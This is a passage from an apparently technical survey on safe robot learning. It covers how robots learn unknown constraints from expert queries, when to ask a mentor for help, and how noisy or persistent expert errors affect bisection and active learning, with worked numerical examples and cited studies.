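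2. Divide the round's queries so that the largest remaining uncertainty about any uncertain option is as small as possible. A query may concern a settled option if it reveals something about an uncertain one.
3. Estimate the weights φ from the answers, and compute a confidence interval for each option's constraint value.
4. Settle an option as forbidden if its whole interval is above the limit, or as allowed if its whole interval is at or below the limit. Drop any option that earns less than the best one known to be allowed.
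5. If no uncertain options are left, stop and choose the best allowed one. Otherwise start another round.

For example, the intervals for four controllers might look like this after a few rounds:

| Controller | Reward | Interval for the constraint value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Forbidden |
| Q | 9 | −0.1 to 0.3 | Uncertain |
| R | 7 | −0.6 to −0.2 | Allowed, best so far |
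| S | 4 | −0.3 to 0.1 | Dropped |

The learner does not know whether S is allowed, but R earns more than S, so finding out would not change the choice. Only Q is still worth checking. If Q is allowed, it replaces R; otherwise the learner stops with R.

Each round is long enough to halve the maximum width allowed for the uncertain intervals. Once the intervals are narrower than the distance Δ, none of them can straddle the constraint's limit, and the learner stops. For Δ = 0.1, this takes four rounds. In the worst case, the total number of queries is within logarithmic factors of d/Δ². Since halving a width takes about four times as many queries, most of the queries go to the last few cases close to the limit.

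In one set of synthetic problems, Lindner and colleagues added features that were irrelevant to the choice between the two best options. The even approach needed more queries with each added feature, while Adaptive Constraint Learning did not. It needed nearly as few queries as an ideal method that used the true weights to choose its queries.

The version with the guarantee is awkward to use because it throws away all earlier answers at the start of each round. This keeps its confidence intervals valid, since the choice of queries within a round doesn't depend on the answers used to estimate the weights. A greedy version keeps every answer and can stop at any time, but the known intervals for queries chosen using earlier answers are wider by a factor of about √d. In the experiments, the greedy version needed more queries than the version with rounds unless the researchers narrowed the intervals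 by hand.

### What 100,000 answers would mean for a person

Lindner and colleagues also tested the method in a driving simulation. The learner chose from a set of ready-made controllers. The reward was for keeping to a target speed, and the unknown constraint combined offences such as leaving the road, reversing, speeding and driving too close to another car. A simulated judge gave yes-or-no answers, and the probability of each answer depended on the controller's constraint value.

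Adaptive Constraint Learning was the most efficient of the methods with a guarantee, but needed about 100,000 answers. The greedy version with hand-tuned confidence intervals needed about 1,000. It always found the right controller once the intervals were above a certain width, although no theorem guarantees this.

At five seconds per answer, 100,000 answers would take 139 hours, and 1,000 would take about an hour and 25 minutes, so a person could realistically use only the version without a guarantee. A developer can tune its interval widths on simulated problems where the right answer is known, but the same widths may not work for real people. Erring slightly wide seems wise, because intervals that are too narrow make the learner stop early, and it may then choose a forbidden option.

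The calculation also assumes that the noise in each answer is independent. This is plausible if every answer comes from a different passenger. But a single expert who watches the same drive 1,000 times will probably give the same verdict each time, so the repetitions would add little. If one expert knows a rule precisely, such as a minimum distance from people, ten bisection questions would be a far better use of the expert's time.

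Designers can also avoid the hardest cases by treating options close to the limit as forbidden. If they exclude every option within 0.1 of the limit, the learner never has to determine whether an option 0.01 below it is allowed. By the 1/Δ² rule, this could cut the number of queries by a factor of about 100. The learner may pass over an allowed option with a slightly higher reward, but the saving in queries will often justify this.

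These results depend on being free to try forbidden options. Lindner and colleagues compared their greedy algorithm with a rule that, once it has found an allowed option, tries only options known to be allowed. On a simple problem with ten options in a row, this rule needed many more queries. On their other problems it got stuck, because the options known to be allowed provided too little information about the rest.

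### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

A robot at work often has no simulator and must decide whether to act or ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses this decision. At each of T steps, an agent sees its situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the agent never observes these chances. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe minus its own.

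The agent can apply what it learns in one situation to another because of an assumption called *local generalization*. Under this assumption, if two situations are a distance D apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds at most L × D to the risk, for some constant L.

Even so, the first result is that if the agent asks for help on a vanishing fraction of the steps, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1 as T grows, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof uses a version of the independent cells, dividing the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from help in another.

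Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has no guidance in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong action there has an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. But the agent takes about 450,000 such actions, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The second result is positive, but it requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is sufficient if situations arise with enough randomness. If an adversary may choose them, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of the same kind. The agent weights each candidate policy by how well it has matched the mentor, and usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It occasionally asks for help at random, and always asks when the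 current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering.

If n numbers describe a situation, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

Both the total regret and the fraction of steps with a query therefore go to zero, but the fraction falls slowly. Ignoring the constants, an agent whose situation is described by a single number would query on 10% of a million steps. With three numbers, it would query on 37% of a million steps and 23% of a billion.

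The 2024 analysis counts only catastrophes, so an agent could meet its standard while accomplishing little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, never gets a reset, and may take actions that permanently cut it off from good states. Without help, it cannot reliably do well, because it may face two untried actions, one leading to lasting high reward and the other to lasting low reward, with no way to tell them apart before choosing. With a mentor, both the total regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than T.

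Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, and their regret grew in proportion to that number. The 2025 result allows infinitely many states, but its regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of values that describe each state. With n = 3, the average regret per step falls as T^(−1/8), so a million steps reduce it by a factor of less than six.

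Neither result is specific to constraints, and local generalization fits hard constraints poorly. Suppose a mentor drives forward when the robot is two centimetres from a forbidden zone and stops when it is one centimetre away. Copying the first action at the second position raises the risk from zero to near certainty, so L would have to be close to 100 per metre. The 2024 regret bound is proportional to L, so it would be very weak for this robot. Plaut and colleagues also show that some assumption of this kind is necessary, even when the mentor's policy comes from a class with finite VC dimension. A constraint learner can sometimes use a different assumption, such as that the boundary is a straight line at an unknown distance. The robot can then find the line by bisection, however abruptly the risk changes there.

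## How wrong answers propagate

Bisection can find a distance limit among 1,000 possible values with ten questions because each answer permanently rules out half of the remaining values. A wrong answer rules out the true limit, and later correct answers cannot restore it.

Suppose the true limit is 700 centimetres, so any position closer than that to a person is forbidden. The robot asks about position 500, and the expert mistakenly says it is allowed. The robot now looks for the limit only at 500 or below. It asks about 250, 375 and so on, the expert correctly answers "forbidden" each time, and the robot settles on a limit of 500. Although nine of the ten answers were right, the robot will treat positions 500 to 699 as allowed.

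A false "forbidden" answer is less serious. If the true limit is 200 and the expert says 500 is forbidden, the robot ends up with a limit of 501. It gives up positions 200 to 500 and may have to take longer routes, but it endangers nobody.

An expert who errs 5% of the time gets ten answers in a row right only about 60% of the time. The effect of a mistake depends on which question it occurs on, because the robot's limit ends up next to the position the expert got wrong. A mistake on the first question shifts the limit by 250 centimetres on average, one on the second by 125, and one on the last by only a centimetre or so. An expert who is unsure only within ten centimetres of the true limit can't shift the robot's limit by much more than that.

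The later answers also give evidence that the "allowed" answer was false. The robot would get nine "forbidden" answers in a row if the limit were exactly 500, which had a probability of 0.1% at the start. It would get the same answers if the limit were above 500 and the first answer was wrong, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. The second explanation is about 26 times as likely, but a learner that has already eliminated every limit above 500 cannot consider it.

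### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

A single accuracy figure hides the direction of the errors. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trained robots in simulation to respect constraints learned from comparisons between trajectories and from "safe" or "unsafe" labels. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, two of the methods they compared had almost the same accuracy:

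| Method | Accuracy of the learned constraint | True cost (limit 20) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard preference model | 85% | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| RLSF | 83% | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| True costs known | – | 20.7 | 23.5 |

The standard model underestimated costs, so its robot satisfied the constraint it had learned but exceeded the limit by about a third. RLSF, Chirra and colleagues' method for labeling whole segments, overestimated costs, and its robot stayed well within the limit but earned only a quarter of the available reward.

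### Updating instead of eliminating

A learner that allows for mistakes still considers hypotheses that an answer contradicts. Suppose the true hypothesis in the warehouse is {A, B}, the expert errs 10% of the time, and the first answer, about B, is wrong.

| Latest answer | {A} | {A, B} | {B, C} | {C} | Chance that B is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 50% |
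| "B is allowed" (false) | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 10% |
| "A is forbidden" | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 8% |
| "B is forbidden" | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 44% |
| "B is forbidden" | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 88% |

The correct answer about A makes the robot slightly more wrong about B, because it counts against {B, C}, one of the two hypotheses that forbid B. Under strict elimination, the same two answers would leave only {A}, and a correct answer when the robot asked about B again would contradict it.

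The 44% in the fourth row is what the robot would have believed if it had never asked about B, since one wrong answer and one right answer cancel out. So each mistake wastes two questions, the one the expert got wrong and the one that undoes the mistake.

The robot can recover from a wrong answer only if it asks again. After the second answer, asking about B is still the most informative choice, at 0.18 bits compared with 0.07 for A or C. But a robot that enters any cell with less than a 10% chance of being forbidden would stop asking and drive into B. If it assumed an error rate of 1% when the real rate was 10%, it would estimate a 0.8% chance that B is forbidden, and even a robot with a much lower threshold might stop asking.

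The same approach makes bisection tolerant of errors. The robot gives every possible limit a weight and asks about the position that divides the total weight in half. If it assumes that 5% of answers are wrong, it multiplies the weights of the limits that agree with an answer by 0.95 and the others by 0.05. In the example with a limit of 700, the false "allowed" at 500 leaves a 5% chance that the limit is above 500. As the expert keeps answering "forbidden", this chance rises to 10%, 18%, 34% and 65%, so the sixth question is about a position above 500, near 616.

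Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, prove that a search of this kind among n positions takes about

log₂ n / (1 − H(p))

questions, plus smaller terms that depend on how sure the learner wants to be. Here p is the error rate and H(p) is the entropy of a single answer's error. For 1,000 positions, this is 14 questions with 5% errors, 19 with 10% and 84 with 30%. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no method can do substantially better, and that a few of the questions have to go to the positions right beside the answer.

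These bounds assume that errors occur at random. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses a more pessimistic model, in which an adversary sees each correct label and may flip up to C of them. If C is known, the learner can safely eliminate any hypothesis that more than C answers contradict. With C = 1, the four answers in the table contradict {A} and {B, C} twice each, {C} three times and {A, B} once, so they identify {A, B} with certainty. But the adversary in that paper labels each trajectory only once, so the learner cannot repeat a query to expose a flip.

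### Repeating a question

The simplest defence is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. If an expert errs 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers is wrong 0.9% of the time. For the ten-question bisection with 5% errors, asking each question three times raises the chance of finding the right limit from 60% to 93%, and asking five times raises it to 99%. Asking five times takes 50 answers, though, and weighted bisection needs far fewer.

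Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyses both approaches for classifiers. If a search would take n₀ questions without errors and the error rate is at most α, then repeating each question

ln(n₀/δ) / (½ − α)²

times guarantees the right result with probability 1 − δ. The formula is cautious. For the bisection it asks for 27 repeats to reach 95%, when five are enough. More importantly, the number of repeats grows with the length of the search, so the total grows faster than log N for N hypotheses. Nowak conjectures that repetition cannot avoid this extra factor. Updating weights after every answer does avoid it, provided that the hypotheses meet the same conditions as for generalized binary search.

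All of this requires the errors to be independent. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) calls noise *persistent* if repeating a question always gets the same answer. An expert who makes a careless mistake may well answer correctly the next time, but one who believes that a rule covers only forklifts will give the same wrong answer about the robot every time.

Suppose an expert always answers wrongly for the 2% of cells whose rules they misunderstand, and slips 8% of the time on the rest. The overall error rate is still about 10%. If the robot asks about B five times and hears "allowed" every time, the chance that B is forbidden is about 3%, nearly all of it because the expert may have misunderstood the rules for B. A robot that treated the five answers as independent would put the chance at one in 59,000. According to *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016),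 repeating queries essentially eliminates independent errors, but general forms of persistent noise are much less well understood.

People make both kinds of error. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reports that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Repeating questions can reduce this inconsistency, but it doesn't reveal a mistake that someone makes both times. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people compared attempts by a simulated robot hand to handle a pen, and their preferences contradicted the task's true reward in 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in another. They may have been judging something other than what the reward measures. If each answer independently had a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers would be wrong 68% of the time, so repetition would make errors more common.

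The rule itself may also change. In *The Practical Challenges of Active Learning*, Kagy, Kayadelen and colleagues (2019) collected labels for a model that divides Thai text into words. Halfway through, a revision changed at least one label in 40% of the sentences already done. They point out that more annotators or better ones may not remove this kind of error, because a single highly skilled annotator can make it too. They suggest letting old labels expire, which would limit how long outdated answers can do harm but would also mean asking again about rules that have not changed.

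To expose a persistent error, the learner has to change how it asks or whom it asks. It can ask whether a path through B is safe, describe the situation in other words, or ask someone else.

### Do experts find disputed questions harder?

A learner that chooses queries by disagreement asks about cases near the boundary between its hypotheses, which people may also find hard to judge. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) calls one result *exposure*: the learner collects a larger share of wrong labels than it would by choosing at random.

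Hachey, Alex and Becker looked for this effect in people in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* (2005). Two astronomy students each marked the names of instruments, objects and spectral features in the same 1,000 sentences. The researchers sorted the sentences by how much two models disagreed about them. The students agreed with each other less on the sentences the models disagreed about most, and generally took longer over them. The link was weak, with sentence-level correlations between −0.09 and −0.15. In a live test, choosing sentences by disagreement still reached the same quality with 38.5% fewer words and symbols to label, so the extra difficulty did not cancel the benefit.

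*The Interaction Between Supervised Learning and Crowdsourcing* (Brew, Greene and Cunningham, 2010) found that what is difficult for a classifier only partly overlaps with what is difficult for people. For news articles, the rank correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and disagreement among readers was about 0.6 for judgments of relevance and 0.32 for judgments of whether an article was positive or negative. Two groups of readers matched each other better, at 0.74 and 0.82. The classifier learned most from articles it was unsure about, and also from articles readers agreed on. An ideal query therefore divides the hypotheses but is easy for the expert to answer.

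Expected information gain favors queries the expert can answer reliably, because it subtracts the expected randomness of the expert's answer from a query's score. Volume removal, an older rule, looks for questions whose possible answers are equally likely. In robot experiments on reward learning, it often showed people two trajectories they could not tell apart. Participants in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) each answered 15 questions chosen by each rule and found those chosen by information gain easier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially early on, when a mistake can affect the most later questions.

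A constraint learner needs some estimate of what its expert finds hard, and one way to get it is to ask the expert for a confidence rating. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024), a classifier did better when the researchers subtracted the analysts' uncertainty from the model's before choosing which emails to label. Asking for a rating requires an extra answer per question, and it fails when the expert is confidently wrong.

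### Errors that steer later questions

Each answer also helps determine the learner's next query. Kagy and colleagues drew their sentences equally from two sources. In one batch, the learner chose three times as many from the first source as from the second. With the revised labels, it would have chosen half as many from the first as from the second. Correcting the old labels afterwards could not recover the sentences the learner had passed over.

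A wrong answer affects later questions differently depending on the learner. In the strict bisection, the robot never asks about anything above 500 again. With a committee, an error can instead attract later queries. *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps* (2020), which uses a committee to learn where a vehicle can drive, notes that mislabelled points often have this effect. Asking near the error uses up questions, but some of the answers will probably contradict it. Training each committee member on a different part of the data also limits the influence of any one label.

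In *Evaluating the Impact of Coder Errors on Active Learning*, Rehbein and Ruppenhofer (2011) compared random labelling errors with errors that always favour the most common label. They trained a classifier to tell apart three meanings of a German verb, using up to 1,200 labelled sentences. With random errors, active learning beat random sampling even at a 30% error rate. When every error replaced a rarer meaning with the most common one, active learning fell behind random sampling at about 20%. On a warehouse floor where most cells are allowed, an expert who says "allowed" out of habit gives false "allowed" answers, which are errors of the second kind.

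They also tried a filter in which five classifiers voted on each new label. The learner dropped the label if all five agreed on a different one, and dropped the sentence if the vote was almost evenly split. This improved accuracy in most of the noisier settings. In one run with 10% errors, the learner collected 93 wrong labels, and the filter removed 41 of them, along with 75 correct ones. A constraint learner should not discard answers this way, because a correct "forbidden" answer that the whole committee voted against may be the most valuable one it gets. It could instead use the vote to decide which "allowed" answers to check with a second person.

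### Recent experiments with injected errors

Li, Ruan and Geng tested a constraint learner by flipping some of its preference labels. They compared the standard preference model with their own, which adds a safety margin called a dead zone. The table gives the distance between the learned and true cost distributions, where lower is better.

| Labels flipped | Navigation, with dead zone | Navigation, standard | Driving, with dead zone | Driving, standard |
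|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

In the navigation task, an error rate of 10% more than doubled the distance for the model with a dead zone, and at 30% the model lost its advantage. Errors had less effect in the driving task, which the paper attributes to clearer boundaries, such as lane lines. The distance does not show how many extra violations the errors caused.

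*COLLIE* (2026) tests errors closer to those a safety expert would plausibly make. It assigned random labels to states in a band around the edge of the unsafe region and reports that its robots still learned to avoid that region. As in the bisection, errors close to the true boundary can't move the learned boundary far from it.

In preference learning, errors on close calls are often worse than random errors. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested three simulated robots with a teacher whose mistakes fell on particular kinds of comparison. The learner used RIME, which treats a label as suspect when its reward model strongly predicts the opposite. With 10% errors, targeted mistakes led to lower rewards than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, though the differences were noisy, with only five runs per setting.

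One kind of error affected the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. A disagreement-based learner would face the same pattern if its expert struggled with close cases. When 30% of answers were wrong, one robot's final reward was 182 with these targeted errors and 473 with random errors. RIME is unlikely to catch the targeted errors because the model makes no strong prediction that they would contradict. A second robot did better with targeted errors than with random ones (498 against 363), so the effect also depends on the task.

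Mistakes in choosing between nearly identical options can be almost harmless. When a small vision-language model judged images of a pole balanced on a cart, it was wrong about 46% of the time, yet the agent still learned to balance the pole fairly well. The agent failed completely when errors occurred at the same rate but at random.

Purely random errors are easier to overcome with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 300,000 comparisons, of which 33.6% had the wrong label, and the models improved with scale in much the same way as they did without noise. A learner that can ask an expert only 30 questions cannot rely on errors averaging out like this. Detecting individual errors is also difficult. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is wrong while it trains a language model. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped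 label received a higher estimate than a correct one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When no hypothesis fits every answer

*Agnostic* active learning makes no assumption about why answers and hypotheses disagree. The expert may be careless, or the learner's list may omit the true constraint. The learner aims only for an error rate within ε of ν, the best hypothesis's error rate. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) credits the A² algorithm with the first general guarantee of this kind, and describes a 2007 successor that does not require ν in advance.

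The protection costs a lot of questions. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) gives the usual upper bound, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, as

θ × (d log(1/ε) + d ν²/ε²),

where θ is the disagreement coefficient and d the VC dimension. Learning from randomly chosen states takes at least about d ν/ε². For a distance limit, with θ = 2, d = 1, ν = 5% and ε = 1%, the formulas give about 60 and 500. For 64 independent cells, θ can be 64, and the guarantee for active learning becomes worse than the figure for random choice.

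The ν²/ε² term reflects a limit that the learner can't avoid by choosing its queries more cleverly. Suppose the rule is vague on a tenth of the floor, and the expert answers "forbidden" there 55% of the time. A hypothesis that forbids this area disagrees with 4.5% of answers across the whole floor, and one that allows it disagrees with 5.5%. To tell which fits better with 95% confidence, the learner needs about 270 answers from that area. If the split were 52.5% to 47.5%, it would need about 1,080. A learner that picked states at random would need ten times as many answers in both cases, because only one question in ten would land in the area.

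Better questions cannot remove the problem entirely. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) lets the learner name a set of examples and ask for one with a given label, such as a forbidden cell among 30 cells. In the worst case, this only cuts the number of queries to about ν times the number of random labels needed, or one-twentieth when ν is 5%. Without errors, the saving can be exponential. Active learning does better if errors become rarer at a steady rate away from the boundary. Under a standard condition of this type, *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) proves that the best active learner needs fewer labels than the best passive one for any class of finite VC dimension, except at extreme values of the noise.

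A learner can also avoid asking hundreds of questions about cases where either answer is almost equally likely by leaving them undecided. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) gives a classifier this option, with a slightly smaller penalty for abstaining than for guessing at random. The number of labels then grows only with powers of log(1/ε), without assuming low noise, and the classifier abstains only where the answers are almost equally likely. A robot can abstain by staying out of the vague tenth of the floor, which means it loses the use of that area but avoids at least 270 questions.

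### "Don't know", second opinions and audits

Experts can abstain too. In the earlier example, the expert got B wrong 30% of the time because the floor markings were worn, so an answer was worth only 0.119 bits. Suppose the expert can read the markings 40% of the time and otherwise guesses, which gives the same error rate. If the expert says "don't know" instead of guessing, the question is worth 0.4 bits, more than three times as much, and the robot also learns that it should ask someone else.

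People may abstain more often near a boundary, so an abstention can be a clue to where the boundary lies. The algorithm in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) uses such clues. Under certain conditions it needs close to the fewest possible queries, even though it isn't given the labeller's error or abstention rates. An expert who abstains on every hard question helps little, and the robot then has to avoid many cells that may be allowed.

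With three experts whose 10% errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. For a dangerous cell, it may be better to give each expert a veto. If two experts must both say "allowed" before the robot may enter, the rule wrongly allows a forbidden cell 1% of the time, but it wrongly keeps the robot out of an allowed cell 19% of the time. Neither rule helps if all the experts learned from the same faulty manual.

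Second opinions also use up answers that could have gone to new questions. Brew and colleagues found that, for a fixed budget, one label per article produced a better classifier than several labels for fewer articles, but the result reversed when they added artificial errors. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) proposes sending only the hardest questions to the best people. Its test on real crowdsourced labels had to simulate most of the answers, because the workers had labelled only 9.6% of the possible combinations. Experts may also disagree because each is right about a different situation. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that most methods assume a single true label and treat any variation as noise. If the day supervisor allows B and the night supervisor forbids it, the robot may need a constraint that depends on the time, and averaging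 their answers would hide this.

An *audit* is a question about a randomly chosen state that the learner considers settled. In the bisection with the false "allowed" at 500, the robot believes 501 positions are allowed, but 200 of them are forbidden. Five audits with reliable answers would find at least one of those 200 positions 92% of the time. If only 1% of the supposedly allowed cells are forbidden, the robot needs 299 audits for a 95% chance of finding one. The auditor should be someone other than the original expert, who might repeat the same misunderstanding.

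*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses a similar check when learning safe behaviour from recorded data. It bases a safety score on preferences between trajectories, then uses a separate, held-out set of trajectories labelled "safe" or "unsafe" to decide whether the selected data gets a certificate. Flipping preference labels usually made the score worse, though 5% errors improved it on one task. The flips never invalidated the certificate, because the final check doesn't use the preferences. This protects only against errors in the preferences, so the "safe" and "unsafe" labels must be correct.

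### Requiring more evidence to enter than to stay out

None of these remedies removes every error, so the robot still has to decide how much risk to accept. If violating a constraint costs V and an unnecessary detour costs D, entering a cell that is forbidden with probability p is worthwhile only when

p < D / (V + D).

If a violation is 99 times as bad as a detour, the robot should enter a cell only when the chance that it is forbidden is below 1%. Cell B starts at 50%, so the robot stays out if it asks nothing. If 10% of answers are wrong, each "allowed" answer divides the odds that B is forbidden by nine, so the chance falls to 10%, then 1.2%, then 0.14%. The robot may enter once it has heard "allowed" three more times than "forbidden".

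If B is allowed, this takes 3.75 questions on average. If B is forbidden, the chance that the expert ever clears it is 0.14%, however long the robot keeps asking. These figures again assume that errors are independent. With the expert who misunderstands the rules for 2% of cells, repeating the question could not bring the real risk below 2%, so the robot would need a second source before it could enter.

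The dead zone that Li, Ruan and Geng use builds a similar asymmetry into training. The standard model only has to give unsafe trajectories a cost above zero. Theirs pushes the cost of an unsafe trajectory above a margin δ, while safe trajectories still only have to come out below zero. This is what happened as they widened the margin:

| Margin δ | Navigation: cost (limit 20) | Navigation: reward | Pushing: cost (limit 35) | Pushing: reward |
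|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 34.9 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 30.9 | 3.0 |

A margin of 1 brought both robots within their limits, but the navigating robot lost about 5% of its reward and the pushing robot lost 23%. The researchers knew that 1 was enough because they could measure the true cost in the simulator. Outside the simulator, a designer would have to choose the margin without that measurement, and a margin of 0.1 would have left both robots over the limit.
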